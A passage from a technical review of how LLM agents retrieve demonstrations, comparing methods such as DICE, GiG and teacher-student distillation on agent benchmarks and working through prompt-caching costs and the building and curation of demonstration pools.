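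The simplifications weaken the link further. Using one small model for every summary may limit how much information a summary can hold, but it doesn't make that amount the same for short, simple runs and long, complicated ones. Mutual information is a property of random variables, so it isn't clear what I(d; TK_d) means for a single trajectory. InfoNCE bounds mutual information from below on average, over many matching pairs, so ranking individual candidates by it may not put the most informative one first. The quality of TKₜ also depends on how well a two-billion-parameter model summarizes an unfinished run.

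The text that DICE compares also differs from the text the agent sees. Wang and colleagues use a related theorem to argue for compressing demonstrations into transferable knowledge, but DICE uses the compressed texts only for the search and gives the agent the complete trajectories, including incidental details. The theory reasonably motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works as implemented.

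### What the rewriting adds in practice

The experiments are more convincing. Wang and colleagues added DICE to three kinds of agent, all using GPT-3.5-turbo: ReAct; Reflexion, which reflects on its failures and tries again; and LATS, which explores a tree of possible actions. The pool consisted of successful runs by the same kind of agent on other tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved without and with DICE.

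| Agent | HotpotQA | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 32.1 → 41.4 | 57.5 → 67.9 | 28.0 → 35.0 |
| Reflexion | 51.6 → 58.9 | 74.6 → 82.1 | 35.0 → 38.2 |
| LATS | 63.3 → 71.4 | not given | 38.0 → 39.5 |

The gain on HotpotQA was similar for all three agents, but in WebShop it ranged from 1.5 points for LATS to 7.0 for ReAct. In ALFWorld, the ReAct agent improved on five of the six task types. It succeeded in eight of the 17 games that involved putting two objects somewhere, up from four, while its success rate on cooling tasks stayed the same.

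Most of the gain for ReAct came from choosing demonstrations again at every step. When the program chose them only once, at the start, DICE scored only 0.8 to 3.0 points higher than a search by task description.

Choosing demonstrations only once, at the start of a run, doesn't fully test the rewriting, because there is almost no history to rewrite yet. A fairer test would search at every step with the raw history, or with the latest thought, and compare the results with DICE. Without that comparison, the gain could come from the rewriting or just from using a search key that changes during the run.

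When it chose demonstrations only once, DICE also did about as well as EPR, Rubin and colleagues' trained retriever. DICE scored 36.3% on HotpotQA, 61.2% on ALFWorld and 31.3% on WebShop, while EPR scored 36.5%, 60.3% and 30.1%. This is a good result for DICE because it needs no training, although EPR was designed for tasks with a single output.

On HotpotQA, three demonstrations chosen by DICE worked as well as six random ones. The agent also did better when the chosen demonstrations had higher similarity scores. This suggests that the scores measure something useful, but questions with close matches in the pool may also be more common and easier.

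DICE's lead over random selection grew when the pool contained only demonstrations that scored below 0.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that DICE can still find useful knowledge in poor examples. Restricting the pool may also hurt random selection more than DICE, because random selection can no longer pick a good demonstration by luck.

One HotpotQA question asked for the middle name of the Silicon Valley entrepreneur in the book *The Unwinding*. Both the plain agent and the agent with DICE found the page on Peter Thiel, which begins with "Peter Andreas Thiel". The plain agent searched the page for "middle name", found nothing and gave up, while the agent with DICE answered "Andreas".

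### Keys from what the agent sees

A text search needs a description of the situation, which the agent or another model usually has to write. Searching by the agent's surroundings avoids this step. In robot experiments by Kagaya and colleagues, the program compared the current camera image with images from stored runs. They tested two image-reading models on two simulated benchmarks, with 500 runs in each test. Retrieval raised LLaVA's success rate from 43.4% to 61.6% on kitchen tasks and from 65.4% to 79.2% on general manipulation. CogVLM's rose from 44.2% to 56.9% on kitchen tasks and from 61.5% to 68.8% on general manipulation. For the kitchen tasks, the program searched only stored runs of the same task, so a similar image could not bring in a run with a different goal.

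Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026), in *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, use the arrangement of objects instead. Their method, GiG, turns each observation into a scene graph whose nodes are objects and whose edges are relations, such as a patty being on top of a bun. A graph neural network then updates each object's text embedding using the objects connected to it, and averages the results to produce an embedding of the whole scene.

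The network learns from triplets of scenes. Two come from the same run, one step apart, and the third comes from a different run. For their embeddings a, p and n, the main part of the training loss is

max( 0, ‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + γ )

The loss is zero when the squared distance to the scene from the other run exceeds the squared distance to the neighbouring scene by at least the margin γ. An additional term stops the network from giving every scene the same embedding.

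At each step, the program finds the stored scene closest to the current one. If the distance is below 0.1, it adds the stored run's goal and next action to the prompt. Otherwise it adds nothing. Li and colleagues chose this limit because neighbouring scenes in a run were usually less than 0.1 apart, while scenes from different runs were typically about 0.8 apart.

This search doesn't use the goal, which is the opposite of the problem with averaging. An agent making a burger can learn how to cut an ingredient from a run about making a sandwich, but it has to judge whether the action suits its goal. The training method also places scenes one step apart close together, although they usually call for different actions. An agent that has just cut a lettuce could therefore retrieve a demonstration of cutting one.

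Li and colleagues tested GiG on Robotouille, a cooking simulation with ten recipes and ten starting layouts for each. That makes 100 tasks, so one percentage point is one task. In the asynchronous version, some actions take time, and the agent can do something else while it waits for a patty to cook. The pool held 50 successful runs by Qwen3-235B, covering all ten types of task.

| Version and model | ReAct (%) | GiG without retrieval (%) | GiG with retrieval (%) |
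|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, Qwen3-235B | 74 | 93 | 97 |
| Synchronous, DeepSeek-R1 | 53 | 91 | 88 |
| Synchronous, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 92 | 90 |
| Asynchronous, Qwen3-235B | 31 | 72 | 82 |
| Asynchronous, DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 59 | 86 |
| Asynchronous, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60 | 66 | 66 |
| Synchronous, Qwen3-30B | 28 | 27 | 42 |
| Synchronous, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 20 | 19 | 26 |

With the larger models, much of GiG's lead over ReAct comes from parts that don't involve retrieval. One warns the agent when it returns to an earlier scene, and another uses the simulation's rules to list the result of every possible action. Retrieval made little difference when these parts already brought the agent to around 90%. It helped most with DeepSeek-R1 on the asynchronous tasks, where it added 27 points even though another model had produced the stored runs. It also helped both small models, which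 gained nothing from the rest of GiG.

In a separate test with Qwen3-235B on the synchronous tasks, retrieval alone reached 95%, compared with 93% for the other two parts together and 97% for all three, so retrieval can apparently replace much of what the other parts do. But the main experiments don't include a text search over the same pool, so they don't show that scene graphs make better keys than goals or thoughts.

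Li and colleagues turned off GiG's retrieval for ALFWorld because objects are in different places in every game. GiG's 97% score there, with both Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, therefore comes from its other parts. The text searches that helped in ALFWorld are less affected by this problem, since a thought such as "I need to find a mug" can match a stored run in a house with a different layout.

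## Prompt length, position and cost

An agent sends its whole prompt to the model at every step, so a demonstration that stays in the prompt adds to the cost of each step. The savings can cover this cost, because agents with good demonstrations tend to finish sooner. The cheapest way to show demonstrations depends heavily on prompt caching, since providers charge much less for the beginning of a prompt if it is the same as in an earlier call.

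### Counting the tokens of a run

Suppose that the instructions and the task take up P tokens, the demonstrations take up D, and each step adds h tokens of thoughts, actions and observations. If the opening observation counts as one step's worth of text, the prompt at step t has P + D + ht tokens. Adding up all the steps from 1 to T gives

input tokens ≈ T(P + D) + h · T(T + 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the second grows with the square of that number because the agent resends every old observation at each later step. Stopping a long run early therefore saves a lot.

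For example, let P be 2,000 and h be 300. An agent without demonstrations that takes 25 steps uses 50,000 + 97,500 = 147,500 input tokens. If a 5,000-token demonstration helps it finish in 15 steps, it uses 105,000 + 36,000 = 141,000. The demonstration accounts for 75,000 of these, but the ten steps it saves would have used 81,500. With these numbers, a demonstration reduces the total as long as it has no more than about 5,400 tokens.

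Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Inference-Time Distillation*, using the small model GPT-4.1-mini. The dollar figures below follow from their token counts and the October 2025 prices they used.

| Benchmark | Demonstrations | Steps | Input tokens | Cost per run | Success (%) | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | No | 27.0 | 41,457 | $0.018 | 18 | $0.10 |
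| ALFWorld | Yes | 12.1 | 61,966 | $0.026 | 87 | $0.03 |
| AppWorld | No | 19.3 | 118,430 | $0.051 | 28 | $0.18 |
| AppWorld | Yes | 12.1 | 216,563 | $0.089 | 55 | $0.16 |

On ALFWorld, the demonstrations made the average prompt more than three times as long, but the agent needed fewer than half as many steps, so total token use rose by only 49%. If the runs had still taken 27 steps, the total would probably have passed 140,000 tokens. The number of tokens used per success fell sharply on ALFWorld, where the agent had rarely succeeded without demonstrations, and only slightly on AppWorld.

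Gupta and colleagues report that each additional trajectory adds about 100,000 tokens to an average AppWorld task. Their agent took 12 or 13 steps, so a trajectory must have been roughly 8,000 tokens long. Using two trajectories instead of one raised the average cost of a task by 40%, even though runs were about one step shorter. GPT-4o's success rate rose by less than five points, whichever selection method they used.

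Snippets added very little to the cost, because each one appears in only one call, while a trajectory appears in all 12 calls of a 12-step run.

### A cheap student and an expensive teacher

Demonstrations can also save money by letting a cheaper model perform the tasks. In experiments by Sarukkai and colleagues, the teacher, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran once without demonstrations on 500 ALFWorld training tasks and 147 AppWorld tasks, and its trajectories became the demonstration pool. The student, GPT-4.1-mini, then attempted the test tasks with demonstrations from this pool. The student's input tokens cost $0.40 per million, compared with $3 for the teacher's.

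As in the first author's earlier work on self-generated examples, the program averages the similarities of several keys. At each step, it retrieves snippets of three to five steps from the k best matches. The paper's text lists the keys as the goal, the plan and the current thought, but its algorithm lists the current observation instead of the thought. The algorithm's version is more plausible, because the student writes its thought after the search, in the same call as its action.

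At each step, the student samples three actions. If all three are the same, the program carries out that action; otherwise, the teacher chooses the action. In AppWorld, two pieces of code can look different and do the same thing, so GPT-4.1-mini first judges whether the three are equivalent. Sampling three times triples the output tokens but not the input tokens, which make up most of the cost.

The table shows success rates and costs, with costs given as a percentage of the teacher's. The teacher cost $0.059 per run on ALFWorld and $0.589 on AppWorld.

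| Agent | ALFWorld: success (%) | ALFWorld: cost (%) | AppWorld: success (%) | AppWorld: cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, without demonstrations | 89 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 18 | 31 | 28 | 9 |
| With the fallback only | 63 | 42 | 41 | 30 |
| With demonstrations only | 87 | 43 | 55 | 15 |
| With both | 96 | 41 | 66 | 29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B alone | 50 | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| With demonstrations only | 87 | 14 | 32 | 10 |
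| With both | 93 | 21 | 44 | 19 |

On ALFWorld, GPT-4.1-mini with demonstrations and a fallback to its teacher did better than the teacher alone, at 41% of the cost. The demonstrations explain the better result, because the teacher also reached 94% when it received them. The fallback added almost no cost, because the teacher chose only 3.9% of the actions and the runs became shorter.

On AppWorld, having the teacher choose 22% of the actions raised success by 11 points and nearly doubled the cost. The student nearly matched the teacher on the easiest tasks (91% against 96%) but fell far behind on the hardest (43% against 71%). Three samples can all give the same wrong action, particularly when none of the demonstrations shows the right one. Giving all the hardest tasks to the teacher raised overall success to 78%, but at 71% of the teacher's cost.

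Disagreement between samples may also be a weak signal of when to call the teacher on AppWorld. When Sarukkai and colleagues called the teacher at random steps and gave the student no demonstrations, they solved 33% of the tasks at 22% of the cost and 47% at 39%. The fallback without demonstrations solved 41% at 30%, about what random calls would be expected to solve at that cost. On ALFWorld, the fallback was clearly better than random calls.

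### How many demonstrations to retrieve

Sarukkai and colleagues used six retrieved examples, and they also varied this number, k, with the fallback turned off. On ALFWorld, success rose from 75% with one example to 81% with two and 86% with four. Going from four to ten added only 1.5 points, or two games, while the cost rose from about 35% of the teacher's to 61%.

Adding one demonstration (k = 1) lowered the student's cost from 31% of the teacher's to about 22%, because the shorter runs saved more than the demonstration cost. On AppWorld, one demonstration left the student's cost at about 9% of the teacher's and raised success from 28% to 49%.

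More examples helped less predictably on AppWorld. Success peaked at 57% with five examples, at twice the cost of one, and varied between 52% and 57% as the number of examples rose from three to seven. Five points is only eight or nine tasks, so the peak may be due to chance. Sarukkai and colleagues used three examples.

### When the pool pays for itself

Someone has to pay for the teacher's runs before the student can save anything. The number of test tasks at which the savings cover this cost is

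N\* = C_pool / (C_teacher − C_student)

where C_pool is the cost of building the pool and the other two are costs per task. For ALFWorld, the pool cost 500 × $0.059 = $29.50 and the student with its fallback saved $0.035 per task, so it broke even after 843 tasks. For AppWorld, the pool cost $86.73 and the saving was $0.42, so 207 tasks were enough. Over a million tasks, the savings would come to about $35,000 and $419,000.

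These sums compare the cost of attempts, whether or not they succeed. On AppWorld, the student solves 17 fewer tasks per hundred than the teacher. If a person has to redo each failed task, that work could easily cost more than the $0.42 saved. The calculation also uses full input prices for every token, which affects the result more than it may seem.

### Searching once or at every step

In a separate test, Sarukkai and colleagues compared choosing snippets at every step with choosing whole trajectories once at the start. Both setups used the student without the fallback and the same number of examples.

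| Benchmark | When the program searches | Success (%) | Cost (% of the teacher's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | At every step | 87 | 43 |
| ALFWorld | Once | 87 | 54 |
| AppWorld | At every step | 55 | 15 |
| AppWorld | Once | 54 | 24 |

Searching once for demonstrations cost 26% more on ALFWorld and 60% more on AppWorld, and did not improve success. Sarukkai and colleagues conclude that the relevance of the retrieved text matters more than its amount.

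With DICE, however, choosing demonstrations again at every step raised success by 3.7 to 6.7 points. The results probably differ because DICE always showed complete trajectories and changed only the timing of the search, while Sarukkai and colleagues changed both the timing and the length of the examples. Newer examples may have helped their student about as much as losing the surrounding steps hurt it. Their result shows that snippets can replace trajectories when a program keeps updating them, but it doesn't show that updating is useless.

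Their search results also had less room to change during a run, because two thirds of the similarity score comes from the goal and plan, which stay the same, while DICE compares a new summary of the whole history each time. On ALFWorld, which has six types of task, the prompt already held six trajectories, so the student may have had most of what it needed. A high starting score could explain the lack of a gain there, since the student was within two points of the teacher, but not on AppWorld, where it was 28 points behind.

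An experiment that separates these explanations would have to test both whole trajectories and snippets, each chosen either once or at every step. Neither paper includes all four combinations.

### How prompt caching works

When a model processes a prompt, it computes numbers for each token, called key-value states, which it uses to process later tokens and generate its answer. A token's states depend on all the tokens before it, so a provider can reuse saved states from an earlier prompt only up to the first token that differs. If a program changes a word near the top, the model has to reprocess everything after it, even text that hasn't changed.

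OpenAI caches prefixes of at least 1,024 tokens on its recent models. Writing a token to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price and keeps it available for at least 30 minutes. Reading it from the cache costs a tenth of the normal price on most of these models and a twentieth on the newest, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. One write and nine reads at a tenth of the price cost 1.25 + 0.9 = 2.15 times as much as processing the text once, compared with 10 times for ten calls without caching.

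Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same charge for cache writes, with a default cache lifetime of five minutes. Cache reads cost a twentieth of the input price on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. Google charges a tenth of the input price for cached input on Gemini 3.8 Flash, plus an hourly storage fee. Google Cloud will start charging for cache writes on Gemini 4 models in January 2027.

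Prompt caching works well with an agent's history because the program normally adds new steps at the end and leaves the rest unchanged. It works well with demonstrations only if they don't change or if they come after all the text that stays the same.

### When the ranking reverses

Take a run of 12 steps with 2,000 tokens of instructions and 500 tokens of history per step. The program can show demonstrations in one of four ways:

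- **Fixed trajectory at the front:** one trajectory of 8,000 tokens, chosen before the run.
- **New trajectory at the front:** a different trajectory of 8,000 tokens at every step.
- **New snippets at the front:** 3,000 tokens of snippets between the instructions and the history, replaced at every step.
- **New snippets after the history:** the same snippets at the very end of the prompt.

The table gives the input cost of 1,000 such runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol both cost $2 per million input tokens, $2.50 per million for cache writes and $0.10 per million for cache reads, according to Anthropic and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. For Claude Fable 5.2, the prices are $8, $10 and $0.20. The calculation assumes that the program caches only reusable text, each run starts with an empty cache and no entry expires during the run.

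| Demonstrations | Input tokens per run | Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol, no caching | The same, with caching | Fable 5.2, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trajectory at the front | 159,000 | $318 | $54 | $189 |
| New trajectory at the front | 159,000 | $318 | $277 | $1,104 |
| New snippets at the front | 99,000 | $198 | $157 | $624 |
| New snippets after the history | 99,000 | $198 | $98 | $379 |

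Without caching, cost depends only on the number of tokens, so snippets are cheaper wherever they appear in the prompt. With caching, the fixed trajectory is the cheapest of the four, although its prompts are the longest. The agent pays 1.25 times the normal price for the first read of the trajectory and a twentieth of the normal price for each of the 11 later reads, or 1.8 times the normal price in total. It pays the full price for new snippets all 12 times.

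In general, a fixed trajectory of D tokens costs less than snippets of E tokens at the end of the prompt if

D · (1.25 + (T − 1) · r) < T · E

where r is the price of a read as a fraction of the input price. With r = 0.05 and 12 steps, the trajectory is cheaper as long as it is less than 6.7 times as long as the snippets. For a trajectory of 8,000 tokens, the ranking therefore reverses when the snippets average 1,200 tokens per step. Shorter snippets remain cheaper, and Gupta and colleagues' snippets may be short enough, since many steps have no match above their threshold. The limit rises from 6.7 to 11 in a run of 30 steps, so caching favours fixed trajectories more as runs get longer.

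In this example, putting snippets at the front of the prompt costs more than using a fixed trajectory, however short the snippets are. The model has to process the whole history again at every step, which comes to 39,000 tokens at full price, while the entire run with a fixed trajectory costs the equivalent of about 27,000.

Updating whole trajectories at every step, as DICE does, has the biggest hidden cost. With caching, it costs about five times as much as keeping one fixed trajectory, though the two cost the same without caching. A few extra percentage points of success may be worth that, but the same money could buy several more fixed trajectories or a better model.

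Task-level retrieval keeps nearly all of the benefit of caching, since the trajectory changes only between runs. Using a single fixed trajectory for all tasks would save about two cents more per run with Sonnet 5.5, because later runs could read it from the cache instead of writing it again. The gains from retrieval on AppWorld are worth this small extra cost.

Long prompts can be expensive even with caching. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, costs five times as much per token once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count towards this threshold. A few extra trajectories could push the last steps of a long run over it.

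### What caching saves in practice

Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured the savings on agents that answer research questions by searching the web. Each agent had 10,000 tokens of instructions, as many as the instructions and fixed trajectory combined in the example above. They ran 40 sessions for each model and caching method. For the baseline, they put a new random identifier at the start of the prompt in every call, so nothing after it could match the cache. Changing the examples near the front of the prompt has almost the same effect.

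| Model | Cost saved by caching (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79–81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78–79 |
| GPT-4o | 46–48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28–41 |

The ranges cover three methods, which cached either the whole prompt, only the instructions, or everything except the search results. GPT-4o saved less because its cached tokens cost half the normal price instead of a tenth. Gemini probably saved less because Google didn't guarantee savings from automatic caching. With 50,000 tokens of instructions, GPT-5.2's savings reached 89%. Varying the number of tool calls from 3 to 50 made little difference.

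Caching also shortened the wait for the first token, by 6% to 31% with the best method for each model, but caching the whole prompt made GPT-4o 8.8% slower to respond. Lumer and colleagues suggest that saving search results to the cache takes time and brings little benefit. They recommend caching only stable text, but every method cut their costs by about the same amount because the instructions were so long. Caching the history should matter more in an agent with short instructions and a long history, as OpenAI notes in its guide.

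Their figures leave out part of the cost of writing the instructions to the cache, because they did this in warm-up calls before the test. A single, isolated run would save somewhat less.

Agents often lose these savings by accident. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Silent and Costly*, studied 120 caching defects that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agent systems. In 41 of them, the program failed to keep the beginning of the prompt the same. One agent put the current time, down to fractions of a second, at the top of its instructions. Another rebuilt its instructions in a different form at every turn, which raised the cost by about 75%. A third removed old images from the history after three turns, which changed text already in the cache.

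In 108 of the 120 cases, the defect caused no error. The agent gave the same answers, but the bill changed. A developer who adds step-level retrieval at the front of a prompt could make the same mistake, and an accuracy test wouldn't reveal it.

OpenAI's default settings can add to the cost because they cache text up to the end of the latest message. If that message holds snippets the program will replace next, the extra 25% goes toward a cache entry that won't be used. The program can avoid this by marking the end of the history as the point where caching stops.

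### Caching and the teacher-student results

Sarukkai and colleagues left caching out of their costs and named it as future work. Their prompts place the retrieved examples in the opening instructions, before the history, so the version that searched at every step could have cached very little, while the version that searched once could have cached nearly everything. Cutting the latter's cost by 20% on ALFWorld and 38% on AppWorld would be enough to cancel the advantage of searching at every step. Lumer and colleagues measured larger savings from caching for both OpenAI models. Caching would therefore probably give the advantage to searching once, at least on AppWorld, where the prompts are long.

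Caching would make the teacher cheaper too, because its prompt contains no demonstrations and grows only at the end. If the prompt grew steadily, an average AppWorld run would cost about $0.15 at Claude Sonnet 4.5's cache prices instead of $0.59, a saving close to the 78% that Lumer and colleagues measured with the same model. The student with its fallback cost $0.17 and solved fewer tasks. If it couldn't use the cache, its savings would never pay for the pool, rather than doing so after 207 tasks. The student without the fallback would still be cheaper than the teacher, at $0.09, but it solved only 55% of the tasks.

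ALFWorld is harder to predict, since the teacher's prompts there averaged about 1,350 tokens, not far above the minimum for caching.

Cheap models have also become cheaper relative to strong ones. GPT-4.1-mini's input price was about a seventh of the teacher's, while Claude Haiku 5.5 costs a twentieth as much as Sonnet 5.5 for prompts up to 100,000 tokens. New input tokens for Haiku cost the same as cached ones for Sonnet, $0.10 per million. A student with changing demonstrations could therefore still cost less than a teacher that uses the cache, provided its prompts aren't much longer. A student with fixed demonstrations would save much more.

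### Where the demonstrations go in the prompt

A prompt costs less when fixed demonstrations go at the front and changing ones at the end, but the model may not use both equally well.

In a long run, a trajectory at the front of the prompt can be tens of thousands of tokens away from the step it is supposed to help with. Gupta and colleagues put their snippets at the end so that they come right before the model writes its next thought.

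Evidence from simpler tasks suggests the opposite. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) tested four positions with ten open models on eight language tasks. Accuracy was higher and answers were more stable when the demonstrations were in the system prompt, which holds the general instructions, than when they came later, in the user's message. Putting them at the very end of the user's message changed many answers without making more of them correct. The effect of position was strongest in small models, and no position was best for every model and task.

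These results may not carry over to agents. In a single-question prompt, demonstrations at the end come between the question and the answer, which could distract the model. In an agent's prompt, the latest observation is usually only one step of a long history, and a snippet at the end takes up a small part of the prompt. Gupta and colleagues also tell the model, just before the snippets, that the agent's last thought resembles one from an earlier task, which should make the model less likely to confuse the snippets with the current run.

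Neither Gupta and colleagues, who put the snippets at the end of the prompt, nor Sarukkai and colleagues, who put them at the front, tested the other position. Moving Sarukkai and colleagues' snippets to the end would be simple and, in the worked example, would cut the input cost by 38% with Sonnet 5.5. But the 87% and 55% success rates come from prompts with the examples at the front, and small student models such as GPT-4.1-mini may handle late examples worst.

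## Building and maintaining the pool

A similarity search can only return runs that are in the pool. Most benchmarks supply training tasks and a way to check the result, but few supply trajectories that an agent could imitate, and writing hundreds of them by hand is impractical. Agents therefore usually build the pool themselves. They attempt the training tasks, and a program keeps the runs that succeed. Later runs imitate the stored ones, so they inherit the pool's gaps and mistakes.

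### Solving the training tasks in rounds

Gupta and colleagues built their AppWorld pool with a loop that already uses retrieval. It starts with an empty pool and a list of unsolved tasks, and handles each task on the list as follows:

1. The program retrieves the most similar solved task from the pool, if there is one, and puts its trajectory in the prompt.
2. The agent attempts the new task.
3. AppWorld's automatic tests check the result.
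4. If the run passes, the program adds it to the pool and crosses the task off the list. Otherwise the task waits for the next round.

The loop ends when the list is empty or after a fixed number of rounds. Each success is available immediately, so it can help with the next task.

This suits AppWorld, where every request comes in three variants, because an agent that has solved one variant has a close example to follow for the other two. The loop solved 141 of the 147 training and development tasks. The pool covers 48 of the 49 scenarios in this set, so the agent failed on all three variants of only one request.

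Gupta and colleagues credit the demonstrations with reducing retries and increasing the number of solved tasks. That is plausible given how much demonstrations helped on the test set, although plain retries would also have solved some of the remaining tasks.

The loop also leaves out the tasks the agent can't solve, where it most needs a demonstration. Only six tasks were missing here, but a harder benchmark would have more.

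### Adding successes as they come

Sarukkai and colleagues used a simpler method, trajectory bootstrapping, for the agent that searches by its goal, plan and thought together. The agent attempts each training task once, and the program adds every successful run to the pool. Failed runs are harder to use because they mix good and bad steps, and a program would have to mark which steps the agent should imitate.

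They tested this with GPT-4o-mini on ALFWorld, InterCode-SQL and Wordcraft, a game where the player combines elements to make a target element. The pools started with 18, 10 and 4 human-written trajectories, respectively. Bootstrapping raised success on the test tasks from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld, from 75% to 79% on InterCode-SQL and from 55% to 64% on Wordcraft.

Most of the improvement came from the first quarter of the training tasks. On ALFWorld, the agent reached 84% after 100 tasks, so the first 3% of the tasks provided 11 of the 16 points gained. Sarukkai and colleagues explain that as the pool grows, the search has more trajectories to choose from, so it returns each new one less often.

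Results also varied widely between runs of the same procedure. The model's outputs are partly random, so each run starts with different successes, and these influence which tasks the agent solves next and how. Even within a run, adding trajectories sometimes lowered the success rate. On ALFWorld, the reported margin fell from ±4 points after 100 tasks to ±1 after 3,500, which suggests that luck matters most while the pool is small.

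The human-written examples mattered too, at least on Wordcraft. An agent that started with an empty pool kept improving, but after 4,000 training tasks it still did worse than one that started with a few human-written examples. Gupta and colleagues' loop worked without any, perhaps because GPT-4o could already solve a third of AppWorld's tasks.

### Choosing among pools and trajectories

Sarukkai and colleagues grew five pools in parallel to exploit the variation between runs. After 10 tasks, and each time that number doubles, the program compares how well the five agents have done since the last check and replaces the worst agent's pool with a copy of the best agent's. Copying a whole pool keeps together trajectories that may work well as a group.

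The early comparisons are unreliable. If an agent normally solves 70% of its tasks, its score on ten of them has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the program may well delete a good pool. Sarukkai and colleagues saw occasional drops in success while the pools were small, which they attribute to these noisy estimates.

Their other form of curation gives each trajectory τ a score based on what happened when the search returned it:

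Q(τ) = Σᵢ oᵢ fᵢ / Σᵢ fᵢ

The sums run over the tasks i for which the search returned τ. The outcome oᵢ is 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ is the number of times the search returned τ during that task. A trajectory that appeared in fewer than three tasks gets a neutral score, equal to the agent's average success rate.

Suppose one pool contains trajectory A and another contains trajectory B, which are different solutions to the same training task, cleaning a mug. The invented figures below show how an agent using each pool then did on four more tasks.

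| Later task | Agent with A | Times A appeared | Agent with B | Times B appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a plate | solved | 6 | solved | 2 |
| Clean a cloth | solved | 3 | failed | 5 |
| Put a mug on a desk | failed | 1 | solved | 1 |
| Heat a mug | failed | 2 | failed | 4 |

Both agents solved two of the four tasks, but A appeared mostly in successful runs. A scores (6 + 3) / 12 = 0.75 and B scores (2 + 1) / 12 = 0.25, so the program would keep A. It does this for every training task that at least one agent solved, and combines what it keeps into a single pool.

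The table gives the final success rates.

| Trajectories in the pool | ALFWorld (%) | InterCode-SQL (%) | Wordcraft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 73 | 75 | 55 |
| All successes | 89 | 79 | 64 |
| All successes, copying the best pool | 91 | 78 | 64 |
| Highest-scoring success for each task | 90 | 81 | 72 |
| Both forms of curation | 93 | 82 | 69 |

The best curated pool beats plain bootstrapping by four points (about five games) on ALFWorld, three on InterCode-SQL and eight on Wordcraft. Growing five pools takes five times as many model calls as growing one, but using the finished pool takes no more compute than before.

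Part of the gain from scoring may come from covering more tasks than a single pool does, because the combined pool has a solution for every task that any of the five agents solved. Sarukkai and colleagues tested the score more directly by comparing this pool with one built from the lowest-scoring solution to each task, which covers the same tasks. The high-scoring pool did better at every size on ALFWorld and Wordcraft, but only at small sizes on InterCode-SQL.

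### What the score measures

Q measures an association between a trajectory and success, but the trajectory may not have caused the success. *When to Forget* (2026), which proposes a similar score, notes that a useless record scores well if it often appears alongside useful ones, and that a good record scores badly if the search mostly returns it for hard tasks.

Sarukkai and colleagues' method partly avoids the second problem because it compares only solutions to the same training task. These solutions have the same goal, so the search tends to return them for similar tasks. The first problem remains because, on ALFWorld, the prompt holds six examples at a time and they all share the credit.

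Counting every retrieval also penalises trajectories for long failures. A failed ALFWorld run can last the full 30 steps, while a successful one might take 12. A trajectory that appeared at every step of one success and one failure would score 12 / 42 = 0.29 instead of 0.5. The neutral score doesn't include this penalty, so the program probably favours trajectories it has hardly tested.

To measure a trajectory's causal effect, a program would have to run the same task many times with and without it. *MemCredit* (2026) uses similar interventions to estimate how useful each memory is to a web agent, and reports that few memories have a positive effect. Running such comparisons for every trajectory in a large pool would take a lot of computation.

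### Pool size and coverage gaps

In their later work with a strong teacher model and a cheap student model, Sarukkai and colleagues varied the number of teacher demonstrations in the pool. On ALFWorld, 100 demonstrations raised the student's success rate from 18% to 83.6%, and 500 raised it to 87%. The last 400 cost $23.60 to collect and let the student solve about five more games. Most of the gain from bootstrapping on ALFWorld had also come within the first 100 tasks, probably because the benchmark has only six types of task.

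On AppWorld, even five demonstrations helped substantially, and the student might have improved further with more than the 147 available.

Larger pools also made each run cheaper. On ALFWorld, the student's cost fell from 58% of the teacher's with 20 demonstrations in the pool to 43% with 500. On AppWorld, it fell from 20% with five demonstrations to 15% with 147. The prompt contained the same number of examples, but they matched the task better, so the agent finished in fewer steps.

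To find out why the student still failed so often on AppWorld, Sarukkai and colleagues examined 53 tasks that the teacher had solved and the student had not. They used Gemini 3.0 Flash to compare the two runs on each task and find the step where the teacher made a decisive choice that the student missed. They then had it judge whether the examples in the student's prompt could explain the mistake.

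The judge found an explanation in the examples for 48 of the 53 failures. It attributed 33 of these to a coverage gap, meaning that none of the retrieved examples showed an operation or strategy the student needed. It attributed about four more to contradictory examples. There was only one case where an example showed the right behaviour and the student didn't apply it.

One task was to remove several songs from a Spotify queue. The teacher deleted them from back to front. This order matters because deleting the second song moves the third into its place, so an agent that works from front to back can delete the wrong songs. One of the three examples in the student's prompt showed how to fetch the queue, but none showed an effective way to delete songs from it, and the student failed.

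The figure of 33 probably overstates the problem. The judge was asked what the examples had failed to teach, and almost any mistake fits that description. The teacher solved all 53 tasks with no examples, so a gap in the examples doesn't cause a failure by itself. It would help to know how often the judge finds similar gaps in tasks that the student solved. Sarukkai and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of attribution is imperfect.

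An operation missing from the retrieved examples may still be in the pool. For example, the search may have missed a stored run that shows how to delete songs from a queue. In that case, set selection or a better retrieval key could help. If no such run exists, someone has to collect one. Sarukkai and colleagues recommend collecting demonstrations with a wide variety of operations, and suggest adding new ones to fill the gaps a judge finds.

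### How errors spread

A larger pool helps only if the runs in it are good. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that keep adding their own runs to the pool. They found that the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output, which they call experience-following. An agent that retrieves a wrong solution to a very similar task is therefore likely to repeat the mistake. If the program stores that result too, the pool has two wrong solutions for later runs to copy.

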